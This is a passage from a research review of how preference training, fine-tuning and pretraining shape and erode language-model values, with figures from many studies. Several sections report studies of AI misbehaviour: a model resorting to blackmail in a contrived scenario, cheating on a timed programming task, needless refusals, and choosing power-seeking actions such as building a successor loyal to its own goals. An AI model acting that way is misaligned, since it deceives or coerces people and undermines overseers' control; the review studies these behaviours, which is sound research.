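change in loss ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the old loss at the point where the earlier training ended, and H describes how sharply that loss curves. When the model has learned something fully, g is close to zero and only the curvature matters. Ung and colleagues found that two of their three safety tasks ended in places where the loss curved much more sharply than it did for the capability tasks. Sharper curvature went with more forgetting, and a simple regression on curvature accounted for 85% of the variation. By this account, durability depends on the shape of the loss around the final weights, and learning order matters only if it predicts that shape.

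When the model has only half learned something, g is still large. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in small image networks. When forgetting was slow, the gradient term made up 57% of the estimated change for half-learned tasks and 25% to 35% for well-learned ones. The half-learned tasks also lost more accuracy, 4.1 percentage points on average compared with 0.7 to 1.3. But when forgetting was fast, half-learned tasks lost 21 points and well-learned tasks lost 19 to 35.

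The gradient term can have either sign, so later training may improve a half-learned example or make it worse. Near a minimum, the curvature term can only make it worse. If single preference pairs behave as Kwapong's tasks did, late-learned pairs should change more than early-learned ones, with some improving and others getting worse. The comparison is harder to make in DPO because a pair near the 0.4 threshold still has most of its original gradient weight. In this sense, a typical DPO run leaves even many of its early-learned pairs half learned.

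### Random labels

Random labels act more systematically. Suppose developers continue DPO on the same pairs with the original reference model, but toss a coin at every update to decide which answer counts as chosen. A pair with margin m then receives an upward push of σ(−m) half the time and a downward push of σ(m) the other half. The average is a downward push of

σ(m) − ½

This is 0.32 for the early-learned pair, at a margin of 1.5, and 0.12 for the late-learned pair, at a margin of 0.5. If the two pairs' gradients are otherwise equal in size, the early-learned pair loses margin 2.6 times as fast. But it starts with three times as much margin, so it loses a slightly smaller share of its margin at first and falls below 0.4 later than the late-learned pair.

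Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, reduced 21 multiple-choice tasks to two options per question, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the right answers, and then trained it further on options picked at random. The effect on new questions varied widely by task. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical or whether one sentence followed from another. The model still scored 86% on easy science questions and 77% on recognizing toxic statements. Harder tasks were not consistently more or less resistant to forgetting.

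Zhang and colleagues then compared the order in which the model forgot individual questions with the order in which it learned them. A question counted as learned once the model gave the right option a relative probability of at least 0.6, and as forgotten once that probability fell to 0.6 or below. Across tasks, the questions the model learned first tended to be the ones it forgot last. They describe the relationship as consistent but modest.

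The link between forgetting order and learning order may come partly from the experiment's design. The second round of fine-tuning, which was used to measure learning order, started from the model that random labels had just damaged. A question that fell below 0.6 in the last epoch of forgetting probably started this round just under 0.6, so the model could relearn it almost at once. A question that fell below 0.6 in the first epoch had more time to fall further. Late forgetting would then lead to early relearning even if the original learning order had no effect. The comparison also leaves out the questions that the model never forgot, which may be the most durable.

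However, the simplest version of the threshold problem doesn't seem to explain the result. If the model retained questions only because they started far above 0.6, its initial confidence should have predicted which ones it forgot. Zhang and colleagues found no such correlation for individual questions, although confidence partly predicted which whole tasks the model forgot.

The model mainly stopped using the answers. A linear classifier trained on its internal activity could separate right from wrong answers about as well after the random labels as before. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their fine-tuned models, which stopped writing the deleted expansions of an artificial grammar long before they lost their representation of them. A late-learned preference could therefore be the first to disappear from a model's answers even though the model still represents the distinction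 behind it.

### Reversed labels

If later training rewards the opposite preference, the pairs learned early may lose margin fastest. In the simplified DPO of Im and Li, a persona gains margin four times as fast as another if its two groups of statements lie twice as far apart. Suppose training brings two such personas to average margins of 2.0 and 0.5, and the developers then swap all the labels. If we ignore changes in the gradient weights, the first persona loses margin four times as fast as the second, and both reach zero at about the same time. Neither is more durable if we measure the share of its original margin that remains. But the slower persona falls to 0.4 after a fifth of that time and the faster one after four fifths, so a threshold of 0.4 would again make the late-learned preference look weaker.

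Real models can reverse a preference faster than they learned it. Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on reversed persona labels, starting from either the base model or a model already trained with DPO on the correct labels. The loss fell much faster when training started from the DPO-trained model. This happened for the Buddhism persona, which is easy to distinguish, and for the average utilitarianism persona, which is much less so. They found a similar effect in Mistral-7B. On HH-RLHF, the first steps of reversed training undid most of what preference training had achieved.

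Their explanation is that DPO pushes the internal representations of preferred and non-preferred statements further apart. Later training that depends on the same distinction can use this separation whichever answer it rewards, so the model also learns the opposite preference more easily.

The loss curves alone make the danger look slightly greater than it is. If each run measured change from its own starting model, both losses began at 0.693, even though the DPO-trained model started further from the reversed answers and had to change more before it would give them. The HH-RLHF result is therefore more worrying, since it concerns how much of the earlier training survived. Neither experiment tests whether the pairs a model learned first within a dataset are also the first to flip.

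Random and reversed labels may at least harm performance on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with every label swapped, and the tasks that had resisted random labels also resisted reversed ones. They did not report whether individual questions also kept the same order.

### Preference pairs in a second round of DPO

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) came closest to running the missing experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective, such as helpfulness, and then on another, such as harmlessness. They tested four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. Throughout the second stage, they tracked several hundred to a thousand held-out preference pairs from the first objective.

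They sorted the held-out pairs by margin at the end of the first stage and divided them into quarters. The margin is the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. The table gives the average change in margin during the second stage for the hardest quarter, which started with the lowest margins, and for the easiest.

| Dataset | First objective → second | Hardest quarter | Easiest quarter |
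|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless → helpful | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful → harmless | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity → coherence | −0.011 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence → verbosity | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless → helpful | +0.032 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful → harmless | +0.017 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following → honesty | +0.106 | +0.805 |
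| UltraFeedback | honesty → instruction following | +0.019 | +1.027 |

Across all four quarters, the easiest pairs fared worst in two of the eight cases and best in five. The hardest pairs fared worst in four. That weakly supports "last learned, first forgotten", but in two of those four cases the hard pairs still improved, only less than the others. The largest gains came on UltraFeedback, where the two objectives reward much the same behaviour. Training on instruction following alone had already improved the model on 84% of the honesty pairs.

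The two exceptions may partly reflect chance. Some pairs land in the easiest quarter because their margins happened to be high when the first stage ended, and those margins would tend to fall whatever came next. This effect also makes the gains in the other cases somewhat more impressive. But the HH-RLHF result for helpfulness is large compared with the rest of that dataset, and helpfulness is also where the second stage did the most damage, reducing the average implicit reward margin on helpful pairs from 0.731 to 0.228.

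The choice of measure makes a large difference in one of the other cases, PKU-SafeRLHF. After helpfulness training, the model favoured the helpful answer more than the original model did on 67.3% of the pairs. Harmlessness training then reduced this share to 57.4%, where 50% would mean no net effect, but raised the average implicit reward margin on the same pairs from 0.622 to 1.230. Large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others. By the previous section's retention formula, the model kept 0.43 of its helpfulness training on the first measure and 1.98 on the second.

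Bhandari and colleagues also found that, on average, the second objective did not push directly against the first. The two gradients were almost at right angles in all eight cases, including those with substantial forgetting. An average can hide opposing effects on individual pairs, but the result suggests that a model can lose a preference without being trained against it.

These easy pairs were not necessarily learned early. The margin doesn't use a reference model, so the easiest quarter may include many pairs that the model already got right before the first stage and learned little from. The second stage also taught another preference rather than something unrelated, and each experiment used a single random seed.

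A modest extension would supply most of the missing evidence. The first stage on HH-RLHF took about 281 updates, so recording the margins of 1,000 held-out pairs after every update would require about 281,000 calculations, a small fraction of the millions that the 40 runs of Gao and colleagues probably required. Researchers could then fine-tune copies of the model on recipes, random labels and reversed labels, and compare forgetting between early-learned and late-learned pairs that started with similar margins.

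## Does the training stage matter more than the order within it?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually changes a model's stances more than preference training does, so a model may hold many of its values before it learns its first preference pair. The difference seems to come mainly from the data, because preference training with DPO also changes stances a great deal when the two answers in each pair clearly disagree. Models forget some skills less if pretraining included the relevant data, but the evidence on values is mixed. None of these experiments recorded the order in which a model learned individual examples, so they can't directly compare the effect of the stage with the effect of the order within it.

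### Stances shift early in supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues tracked stances through both stages. They took their 550 questions from a larger set written by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o rated the stance of each answer, as it did for the preference datasets. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

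For each stance, they calculated how far it moved and how quickly:

drift magnitude = average probability of the stance at the end − average probability at the start

drift time = updates until the stance is close to its highest or lowest value / total updates

"Close" here means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme. Both measures describe what the model writes, but the learned step depends on the probabilities of two prewritten answers.

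The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks. In the smallest Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and neutrality neared its peak after 9% of the run. Training on Alpaca hardly changed the same model's neutrality (+0.01) but made it more supportive of immigration (+0.15). Each model moved towards the most common stance in its training data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

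Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced answers. The model may therefore have become neutral on immigration mostly by learning to decline questions about it, which is a common pattern that a few opening words can express. Base models also don't reliably answer questions, so some of the early shift in stance probably comes from the model learning to give an answer.

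### Preference training changes stances when the answers disagree

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), or SimPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have traditionally used with a reward model. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model and trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token.

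The paper calls the resulting changes minimal, which slightly overstates how small they were. It reports results on UltraFeedback for three algorithms and three topics, and the largest change in any stance ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across these nine cases. The 0.27 was a rise in support for action on climate change under SimPO, smaller than the 0.38 from WildChat but larger than the 0.15 from Alpaca.

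They think this happens because the two answers in most standard pairs take nearly the same stance. To test this, they collected 9,453 prompts and had another language model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. Some runs used the supporting answer as the chosen one, and others used the opposing answer. The table shows how much DPO raised the probability of the chosen stance in two models previously trained with SFT on WildChat.

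| Topic | Llama 3 (3B), support chosen | Llama 3 (3B), opposition chosen | Qwen 3 (4B), support chosen | Qwen 3 (4B), opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Climate change action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | +0.16 | +0.50 |
| Progressive economic policy | +0.77 | +0.63 | +0.75 | +0.23 |

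The paper's main text reports the 0.46 for immigration as a change in support, but the full results show that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. DPO moved the model in the direction the data rewarded.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies stances the SFT model already tends to take and moves it only partway towards others. This fits the Qwen model, where support rose more than opposition on 9 of the 11 topics. It fits the Llama model poorly, because opposition rose more than support on 6 of the 11. On abortion, the Llama model's probability of opposition must have reached at least 0.90, which is more than partway. The comparison is imperfect because a stance that is already common has less room to rise.

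The other two algorithms changed the Llama model less. PPO moved no stance by more than 0.14. SimPO raised support for abortion by 0.43 when the supporting answers were chosen, but never raised opposition on any topic by more than 0.04. PPO's effect may be small because it can only reinforce answers the model writes, and a model that has learned from WildChat to stay neutral may rarely write an opposing one. Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute the small effect to PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model. That seems less likely, because after SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policy by 0.54, both more than DPO did. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, though, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

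The learning rates also differed. DPO's was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, and half the rate for SFT. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the algorithms' losses have different scales, but the differences in learning rate may account for some of the apparent differences between algorithms.

SFT also looks faster than it was because drift time is measured as a fraction of the run. On immigration, DPO took 45% of its run to bring support close to its peak and 56% for opposition, while SFT took 9% for neutrality. But the SFT run lasted about 6,000 updates and the DPO runs fewer than 900, so all three changes took roughly 400 to 500 updates. Each DPO update also used only 32 pairs, while each SFT update used 128 examples. The researchers saved SFT checkpoints only every 500 updates, so neutrality could have peaked sooner than they could detect. Even so, the results don't establish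 that SFT teaches a stance faster than DPO.

### Supervised fine-tuning in Gemini

In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported a similar result for two commercial models. The team applied supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data, and compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

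In one test, the models faced dilemmas in which one option was misaligned, and an automated rater also judged whether they had noticed they were being tested. Other tests measured harmful answers, needless refusals, and cheating on a programming task timed by a script the models could not edit. The team also ran 50,000 anonymized user prompts through the models and had automated raters look for problem behaviours. The SFT-only models and the production models got "remarkably similar" results.

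The researchers had not expected this, and they warn against extending the claim to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. They also note that many of the behaviours flagged on user prompts were probably false alarms. If both versions set off the same false alarms, they would look more alike than they are. The comparison also doesn't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of SFT.

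Even when SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, removing the examples that show it often doesn't fix the problem. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind investigated why. The team studied three traits of the SFT-only Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user repeatedly says it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. They fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different teacher models' answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when a newer Gemini model wrote the answers, but not when the team used Olmo's original answers, which came from other companies' models. Distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers.

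The team then narrowed down which answers mattered. For doubts about the date, they were the answers to 734 prompts where at least one answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the trait, and doing the reverse removed it. But when the team deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers everywhere else, the trait hardly changed. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play. Apparently, the remaining Gemini answers were similar enough to produce the trait without the deleted ones, and only examples of a different behaviour could remove it.

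Developers often use an earlier model to write SFT data, which makes it harder to attribute a model's values to one training stage. The earlier model may have acquired a behaviour through reinforcement learning, and the new model then learns that behaviour from the data during SFT. Comparing the new model before and after each stage would show the behaviour appearing in SFT, although it first arose in the earlier model's reinforcement learning.

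### Learned early or taught early

A model can learn a pattern early for two reasons. The pattern may be common or easy to distinguish, so the model needs few updates to learn it. Or developers may put the relevant data in an early training stage, even if the model then needs many updates to learn it.

Suppose developers add thousands of documents about respecting patients' refusals of treatment to the pretraining data. The model might learn this value slowly, over most of pretraining, and still have it before SFT begins. In DPO, the same model might then need only 50 updates to learn to prefer two plain sentences to three headings. It would have learned the value before the style, even though the value took longer to learn. The learned step in DPO would measure only how quickly the model learned the style.

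The experiments on training stages vary the schedule but not how easy something is to learn, so they can't show that a preference learned early within DPO will last.

#### Mixing later data into pretraining

Feng and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments, using models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on general web text, trained it on a target dataset of either music or instructions, and then fine-tuned it on a different dataset. They tested four combinations, such as music followed by chemistry. For some models, they also mixed part of the target data into pretraining.

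In one experiment with music as the target, the second stage ran until the model stopped improving on held-out music data. The loss on music was then nearly the same regardless of how much music was in the pretraining data. A difference appeared only after fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of chemistry, when models with more music in their pretraining data kept a lower loss on music. Since the models had almost equal losses before the chemistry stage, this result avoids the problem that a skill can seem fragile merely because the model never learned it well.

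But these models had also seen more music in total. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues therefore showed each model every music example exactly once, either in pretraining or in the second stage. Moving more of the music into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the second stage but better at it after later training on chemistry. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, which is reasonable for a developer who wants both immediate performance and retention. However, they report that retention improved steadily as the pretraining share rose, so a developer who cared only about retention would favour putting all the music there.

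Mixing a little general text into the second stage further improved retention in the small models, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In the larger model, the general text helped less with retaining the target data but still helped preserve general performance.

#### How early data could protect a skill

To explain the benefit, Feng and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network like the one Saxe and colleagues studied. A feature in such a network grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so one that starts at zero stays there. Suppose a feature is useful for music but is never active on general text or chemistry. A network pretrained without music doesn't develop this feature, and later music training can't create it. The network can then improve at music only by altering features it also uses for other data, and chemistry training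 overwrites those changes. If the network already has the music feature, later music training can build on it, and chemistry training doesn't change it because chemistry data never activate it.

A little music in the pretraining data can be enough for the network to learn the feature. If a fraction α of the data is music, and the feature has strength β in music, its effective strength during pretraining is αβ. A feature of strength 50 would have an effective strength of 1 if music made up 2% of the data. In this account, the schedule works because the added music moves the feature far enough up the learning order for the network to learn it before pretraining ends.

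The theory exaggerates the effect because features in real networks rarely start at exactly zero. By Saxe and colleagues' equation, a feature of strength 1 takes more than twice as long to reach 90% of its final size when it starts at one millionth as when it starts at 0.01. The delay is considerable, but the network eventually learns the feature.

The experiments measured loss on music and instructions, not values, and the last stage was always SFT. They don't show whether a value taught in pretraining would survive DPO on preference pairs that favor the opposite value.

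### Values taught before post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI systems in pretraining data affect how a model later behaves. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens of web text. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as building a successor loyal to the model's own goals.

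The base model trained on the extra documents picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. Both models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. After that, when a prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 9% for the model trained on the documents and 34% for the other.

This is good evidence that an effect of pretraining can survive a realistic amount of later training. But the safety examples in that training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself, so the later training hardly addressed the value taught by the documents. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition and tested them with two-option questions, which are far from realistic.

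Their other results don't fit a simple rule that what comes first lasts longest. Adding documents about misaligned AI systems raised one model's rate of misaligned choices before post-training from 45% to 51%, yet after SFT and DPO it made fewer such choices than the model without extra documents. The documents about good behaviour also worked almost as well when they came late in base-model training, so it was enough for them to come before SFT. Adding them only in the last 1% of that training led to a misaligned-choice rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout, even though the late version used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

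#### A value that faded

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) got a less durable result with compassion for animals. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and SFT in which developers continue to train a model on documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. The table shows both copies' scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

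| Unrelated examples since training on compassion | Documents | Questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents had a much larger effect at first, but their advantage was gone after 5,000 unrelated examples. Forgetting was only part of the reason, since the copy trained on questions and answers gained 11 points during the unrelated training, perhaps because it got better at answering questions of any kind. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the answers contained only 0.19 million.

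Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of stages explains why their value faded while the one taught by Tice and colleagues lasted. Their Llama model had already been instruction-tuned when they trained it on the animal documents. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, SFT on ordinary instructions still greatly reduced compassion. The amount of data may matter more. Even the late version of Tice and colleagues' documents contained about 500 million tokens, roughly a hundred times as many as the animal documents.

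#### When to start safety training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They started adding refusals and safer rewrites of harmful text at the beginning, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. Until then, the models trained only on harmless text.

With ordinary sampling, the models first given safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after instruction tuning, even though a later start meant less safety data overall. With a search method that drops continuations the model itself is likely to mark as unsafe, starting at the beginning worked best. The paper is inconsistent about which start worked best after the models were fine-tuned on mathematics. Its abstract says that starting at 20% to 60% gave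 the clearest benefit, while the caption to those results favours starting at 0% or 20%.

Removing harmful text from pretraining has a weakness similar to the one Google DeepMind found in filtering SFT data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every statement about which drug would cause a given harm, but kept statements about what each drug does. After fine-tuning on harmless data, attempts to get the model to name such a drug still succeeded 43% of the time. The model could evidently work backwards from the facts it had. When the researchers also inserted short judgements of whether the preceding text was safe, the success rate fell to 2%. They used similar judgements in SFT, so the improvement can't be credited to pretraining alone.

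### Does pretraining pull a model back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why values taught late might be fragile. They argue that a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when later training disturbs it, and they call this tendency elasticity. Their theorem concerns a model trained on a large dataset D₁, a small dataset D₂ and a still smaller disturbance. As the disturbance grows, the model's fit to both datasets gets worse, and up to a constant factor

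(loss of fit to D₂) / (loss of fit to D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|

where |D| is the size of a dataset. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and preference training 100 million, the model's fit to the preference data would deteriorate about 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same force.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual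 examples, hypothesizing that those with the largest gradients in later fine-tuning contribute most to the return to pretrained behaviour.

But training on unsafe answers pushes a model towards unsafe behaviour whether or not pretraining also does. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need later training data unrelated to safety. Im and Li found that DPO also makes the opposite preference easier to learn, which suggests another explanation for the faster decline.

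Ji and colleagues also saved several checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as resistance to alignment. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it may be lower because earlier checkpoints write text that is easier to imitate.

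A more basic limitation of the theorem is that it assumes the model trains on all the datasets together, with no separate stages. It predicts that the effects of a large dataset will outlast those of a small one, but it can't predict whether training on a dataset earlier makes its effects last longer. In the fixed-budget experiment by Feng and colleagues, every model saw the same amount of music, but the models that saw more of it in pretraining retained it better. Dataset size can't explain that difference, so timing must matter too, at least for a skill like this one.

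## What happens when late-learned examples are removed or reordered?

Removing the hardest half of a preference dataset can more than double a model's win rate against a stronger model, but the model can also lose much of its mathematical skill. Changing only the order of the pairs usually has a smaller effect. Some researchers recommend training on the hardest pairs instead, and different definitions of difficulty explain only part of the disagreement.

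### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turned their ranking of preference pairs into a training method called Selective DPO, which has three steps:

1. Rank every pair by its validation loss, using scoring models that did not train on it.
2. Discard the pairs with the highest validation loss.
3. Run DPO on the rest, from the easiest pair to the hardest.

The final run starts again from the SFT model. Developers choose how many pairs to keep, and Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback, about 30,500 pairs. Counting the scoring models, the method takes about three and a half times as much training as DPO on the full dataset.

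The table shows each model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, before and after the adjustment for answer length.

| Model | Win rate | SFT | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | unadjusted | 6.2% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | adjusted for length | 8.4% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | unadjusted | 4.6% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | adjusted for length | 6.2% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

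Longer answers account for part of the gain. Adjusting for length raises the win rates of the ordinary DPO models and lowers those of the Selective DPO models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers. Mistral still gains 12 points after the adjustment. The DPO figures come from another team's earlier work, so differences in training settings may also have contributed. But Gao and colleagues also ran ordinary DPO themselves, tuning the learning rate for it and reusing that rate for the other arrangements. In those runs, all four models they tried did better without the hard pairs.

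Those runs also separated the effect of removing pairs from the effect of sorting them. Some used all the pairs in random order, some used all of them from easy to hard, and others used only the easy pairs in random order. Easy pairs gave similar results whether sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. The researchers suspected that the sorted runs got worse towards the end because the models were forgetting the easy pairs, so they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch. This didn't help, and neither did changing the learning rate.

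Others have had less success with the method. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reran it with a newer judge, GPT-4.1. On UltraFeedback, Selective DPO raised the Llama 3 model's unadjusted win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from length. With an instruction-tuned version of the same model, Selective DPO's unadjusted win rate was 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary DPO. A gap this large may point to poorly chosen settings, though the paper reports a best effort to tune the method.

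### The cost in mathematics

Gao and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO in all four models, but only Mistral's score collapsed. That score recovered to 28.6 when Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%.

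Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that mathematical pairs are often hard, so the method discards them and the model loses mathematical skill. The other is that GSM8K requires the final answer in a fixed format, and the Mistral model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring program did not accept. The recovery at 60% fits both explanations, because the extra 6,100 or so pairs could have preserved either the skill or the format. Regrading the answers while ignoring format would show how much each explanation contributes, but they don't report doing this.

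Either way, Mistral could solve many of these problems before preference training began, so the hard pairs may have been useful without teaching it mathematics, by helping it keep a skill it already had. A pair's late place in the learning order doesn't show whether it helped in this way.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, found a similar loss across a wider range of skills. The "alignment tax" is the loss of general ability that preference training can cause. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF and averaged its scores on five tests covering knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. Training on all the pairs lowered the average by 5.4 points. A random 5% of the pairs lowered it by only 1.1 points, but the 5% that Selective DPO chose lowered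 it by 5.4, as much as the full dataset. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping a much larger share, so this is a harsh test of their method, but it does show that training on a small set of easy pairs can greatly reduce general ability.

To find out which pairs were responsible, Kim and colleagues measured how much the starting model already favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, using the difference in average log-probability per token. They sorted the pairs into five equal groups by how extreme this difference was and trained a separate model on each group. In the sorting, they gave more weight to positive differences because they had observed that pairs the model already gets right are riskier for its general skills than pairs it gets wrong. Training on the least extreme group lowered the average score by 0.1 points. Training on the most extreme group lowered it by 3.5 points,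 and that model also learned the least about the preferences. Large differences in answer length were harmful too.

Their own selection method, BALIGN, selects pairs with small initial differences, answers of similar length, and vocabulary unlike that of the general tests. Training on 5% of the harmlessness pairs, chosen this way, lowered the average score by 0.9 points. It raised the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly by 10.8 points, compared with 8.7 for training on all the pairs. Developers may therefore be able to avoid much of the drop in general test scores without selecting pairs by difficulty as Gao and colleagues define it.

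### Can larger models use harder pairs?

Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs do harm because they exceed a model's capacity. To test this, they trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the roughly 7,000 Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to hard, and used a reward model to judge the win rate during training. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the results of ten runs and took its peak as the best share of the data to train on. The peak was at 64% of the data (about 4,500 pairs) for the smallest model and 81% (about 5,700 pairs) for the largest.

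This is evidence against the hard pairs being mostly errors, since there is no obvious reason for wrong labels to become useful to a larger model. But in a sorted run, a model that has seen 64% of the data has also completed 64% of its training. The small model may have peaked there because it had trained for too long, and a larger model might take longer to overtrain whatever the order of the pairs. Fitting a parabola can also produce a peak where the win rate only levels off. A better test would train each model size on the easiest 64% and the easiest 81% of pairs in random order, with the same number of updates.

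Capacity is a more plausible explanation for some kinds of pairs than for others. A larger model may be able to do a sum that a smaller one can't, but it is much less clear that size would help with 20 pairs about respecting a patient's refusal of treatment if 5,000 other pairs reward the opposite.

### Are easy or hard pairs better?

Qi and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. They took the hardest 10% of pairs, meaning those with the lowest implicit reward margins under a public model, trained a different 8-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. On all four of their datasets, training on these pairs gave a higher win rate than training on a random 10%, by 0.8 to 2.0 points before adjusting for length. It also beat training on the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons.

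These differences are small. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The advantage is consistent across datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but it is far smaller than the 16 points that Gao and colleagues report for Mistral. On one dataset, Skywork, even training on a random tenth of the data worked better than training on all of it, so part of the benefit there came just from using less data.

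Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the hardest tenth of the pairs. On all four datasets, these models were better at recognizing safe answers than models trained on the full dataset, but worse at judging reasoning. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% with the full dataset to 61.4%. A random tenth reached 63.4%, so most of that loss came from having less data.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also found higher win rates when models were trained on clear pairs rather than close ones, but it argues that the close pairs are still useful with a different loss. Its method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the clear pairs and then SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. For Llama 3, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding prompts, from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method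 is also sensitive to the cutoff between close and clear pairs. When about half the dataset was treated as close, the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 2.6%, below that of the original SFT model.

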